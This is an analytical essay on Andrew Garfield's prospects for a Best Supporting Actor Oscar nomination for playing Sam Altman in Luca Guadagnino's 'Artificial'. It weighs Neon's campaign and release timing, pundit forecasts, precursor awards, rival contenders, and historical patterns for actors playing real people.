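When *Variety* asked Garfield about the Oscar talk in London, he replied, "So flattered that anyone is going to see this film," according to Geo News' *Andrew Garfield reacts to Oscar buzz for 'Artificial'* (2026). Actors are expected to be modest when asked about awards, so his schedule is better evidence of how seriously he takes the campaign. He gave long interviews to *GQ* and *Vanity Fair* in November. His dispute with Altman about the wave also kept the film in the news after the festivals.

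Neon stepped up its campaign in the third week of November. It released a second trailer and, on November 19, a poster with the credit "Art made by humans", naming the design firm Gravillis Inc. and the artist Mike Thompson. The credit is a shrewd appeal to voters whose own work AI might replace. On November 20 Neon held a screening and lunch in New York, where Guadagnino, Garfield, Barbaro and Rich met other celebrities and people from the industry. Lainey (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial is now in the top ten*, thinks these efforts are working. She singles out a moment in the new trailer when Garfield does something with his mouth while a matcha dangles from his hand, and calls it "diabolical". But the film's rise in the forecasts could owe as much to its reviews as to the campaign.

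The Academy regulates much of this activity through campaign rules, which cover online copies for voters, screenings, receptions, social media and private gatherings. The Academy tightened these rules after the Riseborough case. They even limit the number of moderators at a question-and-answer session before the nominations, and that limit rises from one to two for 2026.

### Opening at Christmas

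Neon's release dates closely fit the Oscar voting calendar. *Artificial* opens in a few theaters 17 days before nominations voting begins, then opens wide on January 8, three days before voting. If the wide release goes well, people will be talking about Garfield in the week the actors fill in their ballots. The British release on January 22 comes one day after the nominations. The January expansion may also help with Best Picture, which has extra theatrical requirements. More than a third of last year's eligible films didn't meet them or didn't try to.

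The drawback is that Neon has little time to recover if something goes wrong. A film released in September can survive a weak opening and win admirers by January, but a poor first weekend for *Artificial*, or a public backlash against its treatment of living people, would make headlines just as voting opened. Many voters will also be catching up on dozens of films over the holidays and could easily leave one as long as *Artificial* unwatched.

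Screenings for voters reduce that last risk by letting branch members see the film before Christmas. Festival audiences had also seen it by mid-October, so it will already be known when it opens. Still, the preferential count rewards first choices, and actors who haven't watched *Artificial* by January 15 are unlikely to rank Garfield first.

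## How strong the case for a nomination is

Garfield will probably get a nomination, though the evidence is thinner than his place in the forecasts suggests. By December 6 he had two nominations and no wins from precursor awards, which forecasters use to help predict the Oscars. Actors choose the nominees, and no large group of actors had yet voted on his performance.

### Where the Oscar talk started

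Neon declared *Artificial* an Oscar contender when it bought the film on June 30, but it was promoting its own film, and the claim wasn't specifically about Garfield. Two weeks earlier, the blogger Thatcher (2026) had left Garfield out of a ranking of a dozen possible supporting actors in *99th Academy Awards Predictions*. The omission means little, because Amazon still had the film then and was aiming for 2027. In September, Garfield was still outside the top five, according to Lainey.

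The New York premiere changed this within hours. By 10 p.m. New York time on October 5, 蕃新聞's *安德魯加菲爾德新作《人工智慧》挑戰男配角獎 山姆阿特曼曝曾巧遇劇組* (2026), a Taiwanese report, was calling Garfield a contender for Best Supporting Actor. The next morning Cierro relayed posts by two awards specialists who had seen the film. Matt Neglia of Next Best Picture called the performance one of the most disturbing and transformative of Garfield's career. Clayton Davis of *Variety* called the film Guadagnino's best in a decade and praised Borisov. Neither remark, as Cierro reports them, mentions an Oscar for Garfield, so it is hard to name one person who started the talk, which grew out of the first night's reactions as a whole.

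The London festival added little beyond publicity. A Geo News story and The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield responds to Oscar buzz for Sam Altman film ‘Artificial’* (2026) both centered on Garfield's modest answer to *Variety* on the red carpet. Thatcher moved him up on October 12, but that update covered both festivals, so we can't tell whether London made any difference.

### What the forecasts measure

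Forecasters have disagreed about Garfield's position since then, but they have generally moved him up. Starner (2026), in *2027 Oscars Best Supporting Actor Predictions*, picked Robert Pattinson to win for *The Odyssey* and called such guesses "in no way a science". Awards Radar's *2027 Oscar Predictions* (2026) ranked Garfield third in November, and by the end of that month *Variety* was predicting that he would win.

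| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Garfield's place | What the forecast is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcher | June 14 | Not in the top 12 | One blogger's ranking |
| Thatcher | October 12 | Rising, but not yet first | The same |
| Starner | October 17 | Pictured as a contender | One writer's choice of winner and likely nominees |
| Thatcher | November 10 | First | One blogger's ranking |
| Awards Radar | November 11 | Third | One site's ranking |
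| *Variety*, reported by Lainey | By November 25 | First | A trade paper's projected winner |

All of these are opinions about what other people will do. They were also formed before the season's first prizes on November 30, so none is based on the best evidence now available.

Polls of pundits are easy to misread. In early November Katey Rich (2026), in *Robert Pattinson Is My Oscar Frontrunner*, objected that only 21% of The Ankler's pundits expected a nomination for Pattinson. That doesn't mean he had a 21% chance of one, and pundits who read one another's work can all be wrong together. Betting odds have a similar weakness because many bettors have read the same forecasts.

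Last season gives some idea of how far to trust a December ranking. AwardsWatch's *2026 Oscar Predictions* had Benicio Del Toro, Stellan Skarsgård, Sean Penn, Paul Mescal and Jacob Elordi as its top five. All but Mescal were nominated, and the fifth place went to Delroy Lindo, whom AwardsWatch had ranked eighth. A place in the top three at this stage is a good sign, but actors in Garfield's position sometimes miss out on a nomination.

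### Nominations and prizes so far

The Gotham Awards, New York awards with roots in independent film, announced their nominations on October 27. Garfield was one of ten nominees for Outstanding Supporting Performance, a category for both men and women. It was the film's only nomination, according to Cinemagia's *Gotham Awards 2026/2027* (2026). *Artificial* was not among the eleven nominees for Best Feature, nor was Borisov among the ten for lead performance.

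Garfield lost at the Gotham Awards on November 30. The jury gave two supporting prizes, to Tom Courtenay for *Queen at Sea* and Penélope Cruz for *The Invite*. Small juries choose the winners, so the loss is weak evidence of how thousands of Academy members will vote. The Gothams' best film has gone on to win Best Picture seven times in 22 years (Pond, 2026, *Gotham Awards*).

The New York Film Critics Circle voted the next day and chose Antonio Banderas as supporting actor for *Tony*. *Artificial* won nothing, as the list in Cinemagia's *New York Film Critics Awards 2026* (2026) shows. The circle publishes only winners, so its results don't show how close Garfield came. Its choices also often differ from the Academy's. Pond and Schwartz (2026) report in *New York Film Critics Awards 2026* that the circle's best film also won the Oscar in 31 of 91 years.

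On December 2 the National Board of Review, another New York organization, gave its supporting prize to Steve Buscemi for *Wild Horse Nine*. *Artificial* also missed the board's lists of the year's ten best films and ten best independent films, according to Cinemagia's *National Board Of Review 2026* (2026). That was worse news for Neon, although its *Paper Tiger* made the main list.

Garfield's best result came on December 4, when the Critics Choice Association, a large group of critics and entertainment journalists, nominated him for Best Supporting Actor. The A.V. Club's *The Critics Choice Awards defy the gods and nominate The Odyssey* lists five rivals: Paul Giamatti, Guitarricadelafuente, John Leguizamo, Pattinson and Sam Rockwell. Courtenay, Banderas and Buscemi, who had won the first three prizes, were not nominated. Garfield is the only man with a supporting nomination from both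 the Gothams and Critics Choice, which suggests that both small juries and large groups of journalists like the performance.

Over the five seasons ending with the 2026 Oscars, 22 of the 30 supporting actors nominated for a Critics Choice award went on to Oscar nominations, so about three in four seems a reasonable estimate of Garfield's chance. Winning the Critics Choice award on January 3 would improve that chance a lot, because every winner since the supporting actor prize began in 1995 has received an Oscar nomination for the same performance.

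The evidence that he could win the Oscar itself is much weaker. AwardsWatch's *FINAL 2026 Oscar Predictions* describes how the frontrunner kept changing last season. Del Toro won 22 prizes, including the New York critics' award, then Elordi won Critics Choice and Skarsgård won the Golden Globe. Penn won the British Academy and Screen Actors Guild awards, and then the Oscar. Garfield hasn't won any of this season's equivalents, but most haven't been awarded yet.

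### Giamatti, Rockwell, Pattinson and the rest

Giamatti has been the steadiest favorite. He plays opposite Julianne Moore in *The Debut*, about a housewife who joins a community theater production. Jesse Eisenberg, Garfield's co-star in *The Social Network*, directed the film. Giamatti led Thatcher's list in June and Awards Radar's in November. Like Garfield, he has two nominations and no win, which weakens the argument that Garfield's record makes him due a prize.

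Awards Radar ranked Rockwell second for *Wild Horse Nine*, Martin McDonagh's film about two CIA agents in 1973. He won this Oscar for an earlier McDonagh film, *Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri*. But he has to compete with his co-star Buscemi, who has already won a prize for *Wild Horse Nine*. In May, AwardsWatch's *2027 Oscar Predictions* argued for Buscemi as a respected character actor whom the Academy has never nominated in his 40-year career.

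Pattinson is in the strongest film, *The Odyssey*, which received a record 19 Critics Choice nominations. He has never had an Oscar nomination either, which Starner considers an injustice. The pundits' doubts about him in early November look less convincing after Critics Choice. But the association also nominated his co-star Leguizamo, so Pattinson has to compete with him for voters' first choices.

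Awards Radar ranked Guitarricadelafuente, a Spanish singer, fourth for *La Bola Negra*, which received 11 Critics Choice nominations. Edward Norton could also be nominated. He was not among the six Critics Choice nominees, but *The Invite* won the top Gotham award, and in November Thatcher predicted that he would be one of the five Oscar nominees.

There are five places, so Garfield can finish behind Giamatti, Rockwell and Pattinson and still be nominated. He would miss only if two others also finished ahead of him, and so far no one outside those three has a clearly better case.

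### Garfield's Oscar record

Garfield's two nominations were both for Best Actor and both for playing real people. The first was for *Hacksaw Ridge* (2016), in which he played Desmond Doss, an American army medic who refused to carry a weapon, and the second was for playing Jonathan Larson in *Tick, Tick... Boom!*. The nominations show that the actors branch likes his work, and many of the members who voted for him then will vote again in January.

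His supporting roles have done worse. He had Golden Globe, British Academy and Critics Choice nominations for *The Social Network* but no Oscar nomination. Of the six men Critics Choice nominated for supporting actor that season, only Garfield and Rockwell, who are now rivals again, missed out at the Oscars. Garfield wasn't nominated for playing the television preacher Jim Bakker in *The Eyes of Tammy Faye* either.

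The third disappointment was *After the Hunt*. In an early forecast for last season, Thatcher ranked Garfield second for supporting actor, the film first for Best Picture and Guadagnino first for Best Director. Critics in Venice were lukewarm or hostile, and the film received no nominations. The precedent is awkward because *Artificial* has the same actor and director, but Thatcher made that forecast before anyone had seen the film, while critics have now seen *Artificial* and mostly liked it. By November 25 its Rotten Tomatoes score had risen to 95%, and it had 75 on Metacritic, according to Lainey.

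### Does playing a real person help?

Oscar forecasters often say that voters favor actors who play real people. The last five ceremonies support this for leading men, but much less for supporting ones. The count below leaves out Macbeth and characters only loosely based on someone, such as Timothée Chalamet's table tennis player in *Marty Supreme*.

| Ceremony | Best Supporting Actor nominees playing real people | Best Actor nominees playing real people |
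|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1: J.K. Simmons | 3: Javier Bardem, Andrew Garfield, Will Smith |
| 2023 | None | 1: Austin Butler |
| 2024 | 2: Robert De Niro, Robert Downey Jr. | 3: Bradley Cooper, Colman Domingo, Cillian Murphy |
| 2025 | 2: Edward Norton, Jeremy Strong | 3: Timothée Chalamet, Colman Domingo, Sebastian Stan |
| 2026 | None | 1: Ethan Hawke |
| Total | 5 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

Garfield's own record follows the same pattern. He was nominated for playing real people in two leading roles, but not for his supporting roles as Saverin and Bakker. Moving him to the supporting category may help him in other ways, but it takes away much of this advantage.

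The numbers are small, though, and they vary. At the five ceremonies before these, 13 of the 25 supporting nominees played real people. A count of nominees also can't prove that voters prefer such roles, because it leaves out the actors who played real people and were not nominated. Biographical films tend to attract well-known actors and expensive campaigns, which could explain the pattern even if voters have no such preference.

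A closer precedent is *The Apprentice*, the 2024 film about the young Donald Trump. It too was unflattering to a powerful living man, and it had trouble finding an American distributor. The actors branch nominated both Stan, who played Trump, and Strong, who played the lawyer Roy Cohn. This is only one film, but it suggests that neither a hostile portrait nor a difficult release deters these voters.

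### Villains, Borisov and timing

Altman's unpleasantness in the film shouldn't hurt Garfield much. Penn won last season for a part that AwardsWatch calls "hyper-villainous", and Downey won in 2024 as Lewis Strauss, the official who sets out to ruin J. Robert Oppenheimer. Supporting actors often play the antagonist, and voters are used to rewarding them for it. Voters also accept very large supporting roles. Kieran Culkin won in 2025 for *A Real Pain*, where he is on screen for 64.88% of the film, according to AwardsWatch's *FINAL 2025 Oscar Nomination Predictions*.

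Borisov seemed a greater threat in October, when some critics preferred him, but that praise hasn't led to nominations. The Gothams and Critics Choice both left him out of their lead categories and nominated Garfield in their supporting categories. This gives Neon more reason to concentrate its campaign on Garfield, though it doesn't prove that voters think he is better, since the two men faced different competition.

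The argument from timeliness is that many voters already share Cheshire's worry about Altman's power, especially after the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a topical subject isn't enough. *The Social Reckoning* is also about a technology company, and Strong, who plays Mark Zuckerberg, was sixth on Thatcher's supporting list in June. The film then opened to what Thatcher calls a "dismal" box office and mixed reviews, and Strong isn't among the Critics Choice nominees.

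### Little support for the rest of the film

The best reason to doubt Garfield's chances is that awards groups have shown little interest in the rest of *Artificial*. Voters usually nominate supporting actors from films they admire overall. At the last five ceremonies, 21 of the 25 supporting actor nominees came from films that were also nominated for Best Picture. The exceptions were *Being the Ricardos*, *Causeway*, *A Real Pain* and *The Apprentice*.

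Lainey reported in November that *Artificial* had climbed into the predicted top ten for Best Picture. Since then it has missed the National Board of Review's ten best films and the ten Critics Choice nominees for Best Picture, and Critics Choice didn't nominate Guadagnino for Best Director. Awards Radar ranked Monica Barbaro, the other cast member with an outside chance, only 13th for supporting actress. Of the six Critics Choice nominees for supporting actor, only Garfield and Giamatti are in films that weren't also Critics Choice nominees for Best Picture.

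This could still change if the film is a hit at Christmas, but a weak opening like that of *The Social Reckoning* would leave Garfield depending on voters who already admired him.
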